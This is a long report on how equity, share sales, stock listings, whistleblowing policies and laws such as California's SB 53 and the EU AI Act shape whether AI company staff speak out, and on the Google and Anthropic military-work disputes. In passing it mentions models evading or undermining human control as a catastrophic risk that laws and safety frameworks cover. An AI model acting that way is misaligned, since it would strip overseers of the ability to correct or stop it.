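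Grassley, who had received a copy of the letter, gave Altman until 15 August to say whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. The SEC told Business Insider that it does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists. It does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI since. It may have investigated and found no violation, accepted the company's own corrections, or never opened a case.

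Penalties for comparable clauses have varied widely. In 2023 the SEC fined the investment firm D.E. Shaw $10 million and the energy company Monolith Resources $225,000, according to Legal Dive. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker $148,000 because 148 former staff had signed away their right to whistleblower awards, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). At $1,000 per agreement, a fine covering 500 former OpenAI employees would be $500,000, a trivial sum for a company valued at about $80 billion in 2024.

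Securities law is also a poor fit for this kind of concern, because it protects employees who report that a company has broken the rules on dealing with investors. An employee who thinks a model could help someone build a biological weapon can rely on it only if the company has also misled investors, for example about how thoroughly it tested the model.

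## Equity, share sales and stock market listings

When Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, he risked equity that made up most of his family's wealth. Employees at the leading companies now have far more money at stake. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, about half of its staff may have held stock worth more than $10 million each. Someone with that much money in one company has a reason to avoid anything that could lower its share price. But once they can sell, they can afford to resign or to pay for safety research elsewhere.

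### How companies pay staff in shares

New employees usually receive equity on top of their salary. It may be shares, share-like units such as OpenAI's, or options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price set when the company grants them. Companies also make new grants to people they want to keep. These vest over time too, so a valued employee may always have unvested equity to lose by leaving.

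Options can magnify changes in the share price. Before the listing, Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91, along with 1.1 billion other share awards, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). At a share price of $83, an option to buy at $2.91 is worth about $80, and a 10% fall in the share price removes about a tenth of that. The same fall would wipe out the $8 gain on an option to buy at $75. Recent hires with options can therefore lose a larger share of their gains on bad news than much richer colleagues who joined early.

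Wilson (2026) notes in *AI liquidity* that employees of a private company may owe tax on their stock before they can sell any of it to pay the bill. Tender offers relieve this problem for employees the company allows to take part. After a stock market listing, shareholders can sell to anyone at the market price, although lock-up agreements normally stop insiders from selling most of their shares for the first few months.

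### The employee sales of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI arranged at least eight share sales in the five years to June 2026, which brought its employees more than $9 billion, Wilson reports. It completed another in August. Anthropic, which is younger, first bought back staff shares in May 2025, after investors had valued it at $58 billion. The three largest sales followed:

| Sale | Amount sold | Company valuation | Buyer |
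|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Outside investors |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | Less than $5–6 billion | $350 billion | Outside investors |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI itself |

The October 2025 sale was open to current and former employees who had held their shares for more than two years, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Upsizes Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500 Billion Valuation*. Staff who had joined within the previous two years therefore could not sell. Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender* reports that more than 600 people took part and that about 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each. The average seller therefore received about $11 million, but those 75, about an eighth of the sellers, received about a third of the money.

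Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI employees sold much less stock than the company would have allowed. Some had reached the individual limit, but others evidently preferred to keep their shares. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), relays a report that Anthropic's 2026 employee share sale fell short of the $5–6 billion that investors had been willing to spend, perhaps because employees expected a better price after the listing. Many staff at both companies therefore stayed more exposed to their company's growth than they had to be.

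OpenAI itself bought the shares in the August 2026 sale, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. A sale to outside investors would have cost the company very little, but a buyback uses money that could have gone to chips or salaries. The leadership must therefore have thought that letting staff cash out before a listing was worth about $7 billion.

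### Where the two listings stand

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), its initial public offering came to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion. That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 but had fallen to $81.91 by 24 November.

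Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held about $232 billion in equity, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That is an average of $44 million each, but early employees own a large part of the total. Cameron cites model-based estimates that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and 600 held more than $100 million, which would put a typical holding at around $10 million.

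Most of this wealth is still on paper. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the rest of the timetable from the prospectus. Lock-ups on further batches of shares, including some that belong to business partners, end on 15 December and then on three dates in January and February. A much larger batch of 1.7 billion shares can be sold after Anthropic's annual results, and more after later earnings reports. For much of the coming year, employees will be able to watch the price of their large holdings daily but not sell them in full. Anyone who considers raising a public alarm in these months will know that it could reduce the value of their colleagues' shares.

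OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a listing (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026). In September, Altman ruled out listing that year because the company had a lot to do on safety and alignment (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, it is seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a $1.25 trillion valuation. It had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it had hoped (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

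Altman's explanation may be sincere, since OpenAI paused some of its training over safety problems that autumn. But safety is also an easier reason to give for a delay than lack of demand, and the known facts don't show which mattered more.

### What speaking out can cost

The best evidence on whether equity keeps staff quiet comes from research on accounting fraud. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal studied US companies accused of misstating their accounts. These companies granted more stock options to employees below the top executives while they were misreporting, and those that granted more were less likely to face a whistleblower. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal concluded that managers had an incentive to use options to discourage whistleblowing, and that this seemed to work.

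The study is observational, so other explanations remain possible. A fast-growing company may grant many options and also face more pressure to exaggerate its profits, without meaning to buy silence. The data also exclude undiscovered frauds, so the study may understate the effect if options helped to hide some of them.

The study is good evidence that equity can discourage reporting, but how far this applies to AI safety is less clear. Its estimates can't be carried over to an AI company. Exposing a fraud almost always lowers the share price, because the fraud was holding the price up. A warning about a dangerous model might have little effect on the price, and a serious accident could do far more damage. Employees who hold shares for years therefore have a financial reason to prevent accidents, but this applies only to harm that investors would notice. People who report fraud also have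 legal protection that doesn't cover many safety concerns.

An invented example shows how a share sale could change an employee's calculation. Suppose that an engineer holds $10 million in company shares and is deciding whether to object publicly to a release. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the company will retaliate in a way that costs her half of her unsold shares, for instance by excluding her from future sales. She also thinks there is a 20% chance that her objection will cause a delay that lowers the share price by 10%. She then works out the same figures for the case in which she has already sold half of her holding. (The totals ignore tax and the small overlap between the two risks.)

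| | Before the sale | After selling half |
|---|---|---|
| Unsold shares | $10 million | $5 million |
| Expected loss from retaliation | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected loss from a delay | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Total expected loss | $700,000 | $350,000 |
| Wealth left if both happen | $4.5 million in shares | $5 million in cash and $2.25 million in shares |

The sale halves what she can expect to lose by speaking out. The $5 million she now has probably matters even more, because nobody can take it away and her family would be secure even in the worst outcome.

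How much selling shares protects an employee depends on which shares the company can threaten. Suppose an employee has $10 million in shares, half of them unvested, and the only danger is dismissal, which would cost her the unvested half. A 10% chance of dismissal gives her an expected loss of $500,000. Selling the vested half doesn't change that, because those shares weren't at risk. Selling protects employees best against threats to cancel vested equity, which OpenAI made until 2024. It does much less for someone whose main worry is losing future vesting.

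Employees who sell shares can still end up with more money at stake if the share price rises. Anthropic's valuation roughly tripled between its employee share sale in early 2026 and its listing. Even allowing for the new shares it issued in between, an employee who sold half their shares in that sale probably had more money at stake in November than before selling.

The engineer's colleagues also have a financial stake in her decision. If a delay lowered the share price by 10%, everyone with $10 million in shares would lose $1 million on paper, and few of them would have had any say in the delay. This could make a dissenter unpopular even among people who share her fears. But Anthropic's shares fell by about 16% between the close on their first day of trading and 24 November. Employees who can live with swings of that size might tolerate a delay for safety, especially if they expected the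 price to recover.

### Money to leave and money to give

Companies arrange share sales mainly to retain employees. Fortune noted that OpenAI's 2025 sale could help staff turn down the nine-figure pay packages Meta was offering AI researchers. Wilson likewise describes the sales as a way to ease the frustration of employees who are rich only on paper. But the cash also makes it easier for employees to quit on principle. No published data appear to show whether employees who have sold shares are more likely to resign or criticise their company.

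Equity does not stop everyone from speaking out. In September 2026, about ten weeks before the listing, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused it of racing towards superintelligence. Nolan reports that two team leads who stayed at the company publicly supported some of what he had said. The three people's holdings are not public, but a damaging dispute then could have cost them and their colleagues a lot of money. These three cases don't show how many others stayed quiet because of their equity.

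Staff can also influence AI safety from outside by funding it. Dario Amodei wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that Anthropic's co-founders had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Pre-IPO DAF Transfers*, the company used to add three shares for every one that an employee donated, on up to half of their equity, and now adds one for every one donated, on up to a quarter.

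Under the old terms, an employee with 1,000 shares could donate 500 and have Anthropic add 1,500, so charities would receive 2,000 shares. Under the current terms, charities could receive at most 500 shares from the same holding, half of them from the company. Other shareholders bear part of the cost. In *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg points to a large non-cash expense that Anthropic reported to prospective investors before the listing.

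US tax rules favour donating shares over selling them and donating the cash. Donors can generally deduct the full market value of shares they have held for more than a year, up to a limit that depends on their income, and they owe no tax on the gain. Longterm Wiki estimates that this saves a Californian about 37%. On that estimate, someone with $1 million of shares that cost almost nothing would have roughly $630,000 to donate after selling them, compared with the full $1 million if they gave the shares directly.

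Many employees use donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity. The donor gets the tax deduction immediately, can't take the money back, and recommends later which organisations should receive it. These funds have no minimum payout, so donated money may not reach a safety researcher for years, if ever, and may go to other causes instead. Woo, in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, reports that charities are preparing for a surge of donations, and that many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and often supports neglected causes such as wild animal welfare. Many other staff want to buy a family home or support relatives, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth*.

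Employees who have pledged to donate shares may still care about the share price. Someone who plans to give half of their shares to AI safety research will have more to give if the price rises, so they may hesitate to demand a costly delay for reasons other than greed. Organisations that hope for these donations could be similarly tempted to be lenient towards Anthropic.

### What executives own

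Anthropic's seven co-founders each sold about $280 million of shares in the offering. Anthropic (2026) had announced only that "certain selling stockholders" would sell 23.6 million shares, which equals the founders' combined total. Cameron puts each founder's fortune at more than $20 billion, so each sold less than 2% of their holdings. If the price fell by 10%, a founder would lose about $2 billion and a typical employee about $1 million.

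The founders have far more at stake, but the money may influence them less. With $280 million in cash before tax, and most of the rest promised to charity, they could lose nearly all of their remaining shares and still live as they pleased. Such a loss would matter more to an engineer who has not yet been able to sell enough shares to buy a house.

Altman told Congress in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. If he still has none, a higher share price would not directly make him richer, while many of his staff would gain millions. But he has to pay for the company's computing power. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI in 2026, and $35 billion of that depends on the company going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Equity is therefore a poor guide to which executives will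 put growth first, since even a chief executive with no shares would have a strong reason to meet one of those conditions.

Anthropic's listing also changed the balance of voting power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust still elects a majority of the board. Other employees receive Class E stock, which carries no financial rights but lets them vote on a limited set of matters. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

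This gives Anthropic's staff some formal power, because the founders would need their support against the Trust. Staff could protect a safety decision by refusing to side with the founders. But if the trustees, who own no Anthropic shares, insisted on an expensive delay, the employees voting on whether to overrule them would include thousands with millions of dollars in shares.

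## Whistleblowing policies and laws since 2024

An employee who objects to a decision despite the money at stake can raise it inside the company, with an authority or in public. In 2024, the "right to warn" signatories complained that the law mostly protected reports of illegal conduct. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have published whistleblowing policies, and California and the European Union have introduced rules for AI companies. In the US, safety staff have gained much more from these changes than other employees.

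A hypothetical case shows the gaps in whistleblower protections. An engineer in San Francisco works on making training runs faster and has no safety duties. Her company has cut testing of a new model from six weeks to two. No law requires longer testing, and the company's published safety framework lets management decide how long to test. She thinks the release is reckless because the model might help someone make a biological weapon.

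### Reporting inside the company

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. No competitor published its own for more than a year. AIWI launched a campaign to change this on 30 July 2025 with the press release *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025), backed by more than 30 organisations and experts. Of the six companies it targeted, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had not published their policies. The organisers also wanted figures on how many reports each company received, how it resolved them and how often retaliation followed. They argued in *Call on AI Companies* that companies had no good reason to hide such policies, because they contain procedures and guarantees, not trade secrets.

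One company responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, described the letter in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* but would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it. Only his account appears to be public.

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. The campaign group AIWI, in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), praised the company as the first to do so without pressure from regulators or a scandal. This praise is a little generous, since a California law requiring the largest developers to have an anonymous internal channel took effect two weeks later, although it does not require them to publish their policies. OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one in January 2026. By AIWI's count, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs by then. Google disagrees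 and points to its public code of conduct.

The two published policies differ considerably:

| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners |
| What they can report | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
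| Who handles safety reports | The compliance team | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
| Retaliation | Forbidden, including subtle forms such as isolating someone | Anthropic regards these reports as legally protected from retaliation |

The engineer could use OpenAI's channel, but it might not help her much. OpenAI's policy (2026) separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". If she reported misconduct, the company would aim to acknowledge her report within two business days, investigate whether anyone had broken a rule, and normally update her within 30 days. Her worry about a lawful release would be a safety concern, for which the policy sets no deadlines. The compliance team would check whether the right people were making the decision with enough information, and could refer the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI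 says this is not a formal investigation.

If leadership had already considered and approved the shorter tests, the compliance team could close the engineer's report without judging whether the decision was right. This is understandable, because a company could not function if every employee who lost an argument could reopen it. But it means the channel works best for differences of belief, when the engineer knows something her leaders don't, and helps her little if they know the risk and accept it.

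At Anthropic, the engineer would have no breach to report under the published policy. Anthropic has separate policies for other kinds of misconduct but had not published them when AIWI reviewed this one. An employee who suspected a breach would report it to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final decision on releases with the chief executive. The officer is well placed to correct other people's mistakes, but less so to judge a decision they helped make.

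Staff may not be able to enforce either company's promise in court. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), US employment contracts usually let companies dismiss people at will, and a voluntary policy may not override this. OpenAI's definition of retaliation also excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A company needs some such exception, but a resentful manager could use it to disguise retaliation. AIWI found that OpenAI had wholly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, though OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. The policy still had no appeals process, and it gave staff who were unhappy with the outcome no direct route to the board's safety committee.

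Reporting internally can also be riskier than going straight to an authority. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers had first raised their concerns internally, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same group of people, those who reported internally would be about six times as likely to face retaliation as those who didn't:

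(95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) ≈ 6.3

The figures describe different groups, so the true ratio could be quite different. Some people who go straight to the SEC may escape retaliation only because their employer never finds out.

### What the companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, rates companies' safety practices in its AI Safety Index and asked them about whistleblowing for the late 2025 edition. Its *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) lists Anthropic as a company without a public policy, because Anthropic had not yet published one.

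OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said that their policies covered credible safety concerns even when no specific rule was broken. Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they also covered misleading statements about AI capabilities and protected former employees. OpenAI did not select either option. xAI reported covering only violations of law, although it had told the Future of Life Institute that summer that it covered safety concerns too. It had, however, stopped requiring management approval for investigations and begun allowing anonymous reports.

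The companies described their own policies in these answers, and at least one answer looks too favourable. The Future of Life Institute asked whether companies explicitly protected staff who went to outsiders such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups when internal channels failed. OpenAI chose "Full", the highest option, but added a note that mentioned only government agencies. An employee who relied on the "Full" answer and spoke to a journalist could lose their job.

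### Reporting to an authority in California

California's general whistleblowing law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a manager. It does not protect warnings about dangers that involve no violation of law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law also leaves out contractors, who often test models for AI companies.

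SB 53, in force since January 2026, closes part of this gap. Under the text reproduced by FindLaw, a "covered employee" can warn the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The employee may turn out to be wrong, but must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the company has broken the Act's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

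Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include losing control of a model, if someone is injured as a result, and theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), if it causes harm or financial loss. LawAI notes that a broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only the staff who deal with catastrophic risks. Courts may have to decide which reading applies. The engineer probably isn't covered under either, unless her job includes something like keeping the weights secure.

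The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The engineer's fear of a biological weapon would qualify, but a fear that a chatbot would encourage hundreds of vulnerable users to harm themselves would not, because the harm would occur in separate incidents.

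Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also let covered employees report such dangers anonymously inside the company. They must give the employee monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except that no report goes to an officer or director accused in it. Employees can use this channel if they act in good faith, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee who sincerely reports a hunch and is then identified could therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes them.

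An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. Courts can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether retaliation would deter other staff from reporting. A lawsuit for damages is a more serious threat than the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company the law treats as large.

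An employee with a strong case could still lose a lot before winning. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) warn that foreign staff who lose their jobs may also lose their visas, which makes it hard to stay in the country and pursue a case. They also want laws to state that compensation includes lost equity. Courts would probably award it under current law, but that is little assurance to someone who receives half of their pay in shares.

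The engineer has one other legal route. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee can report a suspected violation under the general law. The engineer could report the shorter tests as a breach if her company had publicly promised six weeks of testing, but it made no such promise. She also has no false statement to report if the company openly admits that it tested for only two weeks.

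Few companies have made safety commitments specific enough that a breach would be clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps such as pausing development. This vagueness is partly reasonable, since nobody knows exactly what future models will require. But SB 53 gives companies a new reason to stay vague, because regulators and staff can enforce a precise commitment more easily.

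The engineer would be better protected in New York, where the law already covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. LawAI interprets such a danger as including significant harm to even one person.

Company leaders have supported some of these protections and resisted others. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. But no AI company openly opposed SB 53, and Anthropic supported it. Transformer notes that SB 53 defines employees more narrowly than SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, and sets a higher bar for what they can disclose. Anthropic had eventually backed SB 1047 too, while criticising its whistleblowing provisions.

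### Europe and the proposed federal law

The EU's AI Act deals with whistleblowers in a single sentence, Article 87, which applies the EU's general Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 to breaches of the Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). This protection started on 2 August 2026.

The directive protects far more people than SB 53. Koivula and Koch list employees, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, along with colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. The directive protects staff whether or not they work on safety. People can report internally or go directly to an authority, and need only reasonable grounds to believe that a breach occurred. If an employer then punishes them, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason.

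The AI Office, the EU body that supervises the most capable models, also launched a reporting channel in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can report suspected breaches anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. For the channel's first eight months, the law did not yet explicitly protect people who used it to report breaches of the AI Act.

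The engineer in San Francisco could apparently use the AI Office's channel too, but the directive would not protect her job, because it applies only to working relationships governed by EU law. A colleague with an Irish contract would be much safer. OpenAI's policy for Ireland lets staff report "actions endangering health, safety, or the environment", so the colleague might not need to identify a breach of the AI Act. However, Koivula and Koch caution that EU countries have implemented the directive unevenly, and that it is unclear whether the directive covers risks from models that a company uses only internally.

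The main federal proposal in the US is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill would let staff warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own manager about a security flaw or safety failure. Anyone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double their lost pay. The bill might well help the engineer, since it is not limited to safety staff in California.

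According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 whistleblower and AI groups wrote in support of the bill to the chair of the Senate committee responsible for it. But by the summer of 2026 the bill had not left that committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

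### Going to the public

Neither SB 53 nor California's general law explicitly protects an employee who goes to the press, even in an emergency. Ganz and Koch want stronger protection in almost every other respect, but they advise US lawmakers against protecting public disclosure because doing so would be unprecedented in the US.

In the EU, employees can go public if they have already reported a breach and nobody took appropriate action in time, usually within three months. They can also do so immediately if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation. OpenAI repeats these conditions in the European appendix to its policy, but the main text, which also applies to engineers in San Francisco, lists media leaks as an example of misconduct. An employee in the EU and one in San Francisco who gave a journalist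 the same document could therefore be in very different legal positions.

The engineer could still say publicly that her company moves too fast, as long as she reveals nothing confidential. But whistleblowing law would probably not protect her job, and without details she might persuade few people.

Employees can also leak information anonymously, but companies look for the source. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories with internal messages and documents to identify which employees had access to the leaked information. Companies have a legitimate interest in finding people who sell secrets to competitors, but the same tool could identify someone who leaked evidence of a danger.

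### Six whistleblowers who gave their names

AIWI has also reviewed what happened to six people who spoke out under their own names. They are Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused OpenAI's exit agreement; Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents; Jack Poulson, who resigned from Google over a censored search engine for China; Timnit Gebru, whom Google pushed out after a dispute over her AI ethics research; Shane Jones, who warned about Microsoft's image generator; and Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla.

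All six whistleblowers tried internal channels before going outside the company. AIWI found that some change at the company followed in every case. Three of the six went on to found organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company they criticised. Krupski won two court cases and about £10,000 but remained unemployed.

The finding that the six whistleblowers tried internal channels first is plausible. It matches the SEC's figures and the experience of Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers and finds that they usually approach the media as a last resort. But six famous cases can't show how well internal channels work. Suppose 100 employees each report a problem internally and their companies fix 80 of the problems. Of the other 20 employees, 14 give up and six go public. All six will have tried internal channels without success, even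 though those channels worked four times out of five. If the companies had fixed nothing and 94 employees had given up, the six public cases would look the same.

The finding that change always followed is weaker still. Cases that lead to changes are more likely to become well known, and AIWI chose these six and 16 anonymous ones from more than 70. It credits Kokotajlo's case with influencing SB 53 in one place but describes the direct link to policy as unknown in another. The change in Jones's case was modest, since Microsoft updated some safety features but never withdrew the product. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies for their versions.

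The 16 anonymous cases, in which insiders went to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026, may be more typical of how AI staff now speak out. Six concerned OpenAI and five concerned xAI. AIWI contends that internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem in all 16, which is difficult to verify from press reports. Its finding that whistleblowers tried internal channels first covers only the six who gave their names.

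## Military work at Google, and the Pentagon dispute of 2026

In 2018, a staff protest led Google to leave a military project and promise not to build AI for weapons. Google later dropped that promise, and in 2026 it went ahead with a much broader Pentagon agreement despite protests from hundreds of employees. These disputes are mostly about how governments already use AI, so they depend less than those discussed earlier on how likely people think a future catastrophe is.

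### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones, partly to help the military choose targets. Google had an 18-month contract to work on it. In April 2018 employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". Software Ethics Casebook reproduces part of the letter.

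Nearly 4,000 employees joined the protest, and about a dozen resigned. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. One employee who resigned had become "less and less impressed" with how the company treated people's concerns. More than a thousand AI researchers also signed an open letter against the contract.

On 1 June, executives told staff that Google would not renew the contract. The Intercept (2018) reported that work would continue until the contract ended in March 2019, and that the company had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts, so the staff got less than they had asked for.

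Google made the promise later that month in its AI Principles, which it called "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". It said it would not design or deploy weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", but said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

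It is unclear whether this pledge would have excluded Maven. The principal purpose of software that labels objects in drone footage is arguably to interpret images, even if officers then use the labels to choose targets. The pledge also did not stop Google from selling general computing services to governments at war. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract with Israel. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract forbids the companies from denying service to particular government bodies. Google says the work is "not directed at" highly sensitive or classified military workloads, but leaked training materials showed that Israel's defence ministry had access to Google's AI tools for detecting faces and tracking objects. Even if Google is right about the contract's purpose, it may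 have little control over how the customer uses its services.

### How the pledge ended

In May 2024, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees, about 5% of its staff, signed an internal letter asking the company to end its military contracts. They argued that such work went against the AI Principles. Time magazine revealed the letter that August and reported that employees had received no meaningful response.

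In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons. In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). Fortune (2025) noted that the blog post about the new principles did not mention the abandoned promises, and that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration.

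Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote the post, Google's *Responsible AI*. They said that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies now published common principles for it. Citing global competition, they wrote, "We believe democracies should lead in AI development," and they wanted companies to work on AI that "supports national security" with governments that shared democratic values. Google would now assess whether each project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks, and would consider whether the project needed custom development or only widely available technology.

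The argument about general-purpose technology has some merit. The same model can summarise medical records and intelligence reports, so it has no obvious principal purpose. That is a good reason to rewrite the pledge as a limit on what customers may do, rather than drop it. Anthropic's model is just as general, and its military contracts did forbid particular uses.

In the same post, Google announced an expanded Frontier Safety Framework that now covered the risk of an AI system deliberately undermining human control. Google's leaders were evidently willing to extend one safety commitment while abandoning another. An employee worried mainly about losing control of AI might have been pleased with the announcement overall, but one worried mainly about war would have been appalled.

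Pichai had outlined the original promises himself. He may have changed his mind about the ethics of weapons, but the change in Google's circumstances is easier to document. Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* reports that the company had been steadily rebuilding its military business and competing with Amazon and Microsoft for defence cloud contracts.

### What the Pentagon asked of Anthropic

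By early 2026, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) was pressing AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models in classified operations, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. Anthropic already supplied its model Claude to the department but prohibited its use for mass surveillance inside the United States and for fully autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision.

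Pete Hegseth, the department's head, gave Anthropic until 5:01 pm on 27 February to remove both prohibitions. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* reports that he threatened to stop using Claude and to use national security powers to penalise the company further. Anthropic stood to lose a $200 million contract, according to Tom's Hardware.

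Dario Amodei, the chief executive, refused the evening before the deadline. In Anthropic's published statement, he argued that current AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He said the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to help it improve their reliability. This objection depends on a belief about the technology, so he might drop it if the systems improved. He objected to mass domestic surveillance because it is undemocratic, and a more reliable model would make that problem worse.

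On 27 February, Hegseth responded to Anthropic's refusal by ordering the department to classify the company as a supply chain risk to national security, MeriTalk reported. Trump announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also ordered defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and the case was still pending in May.

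### "We Will Not Be Divided"

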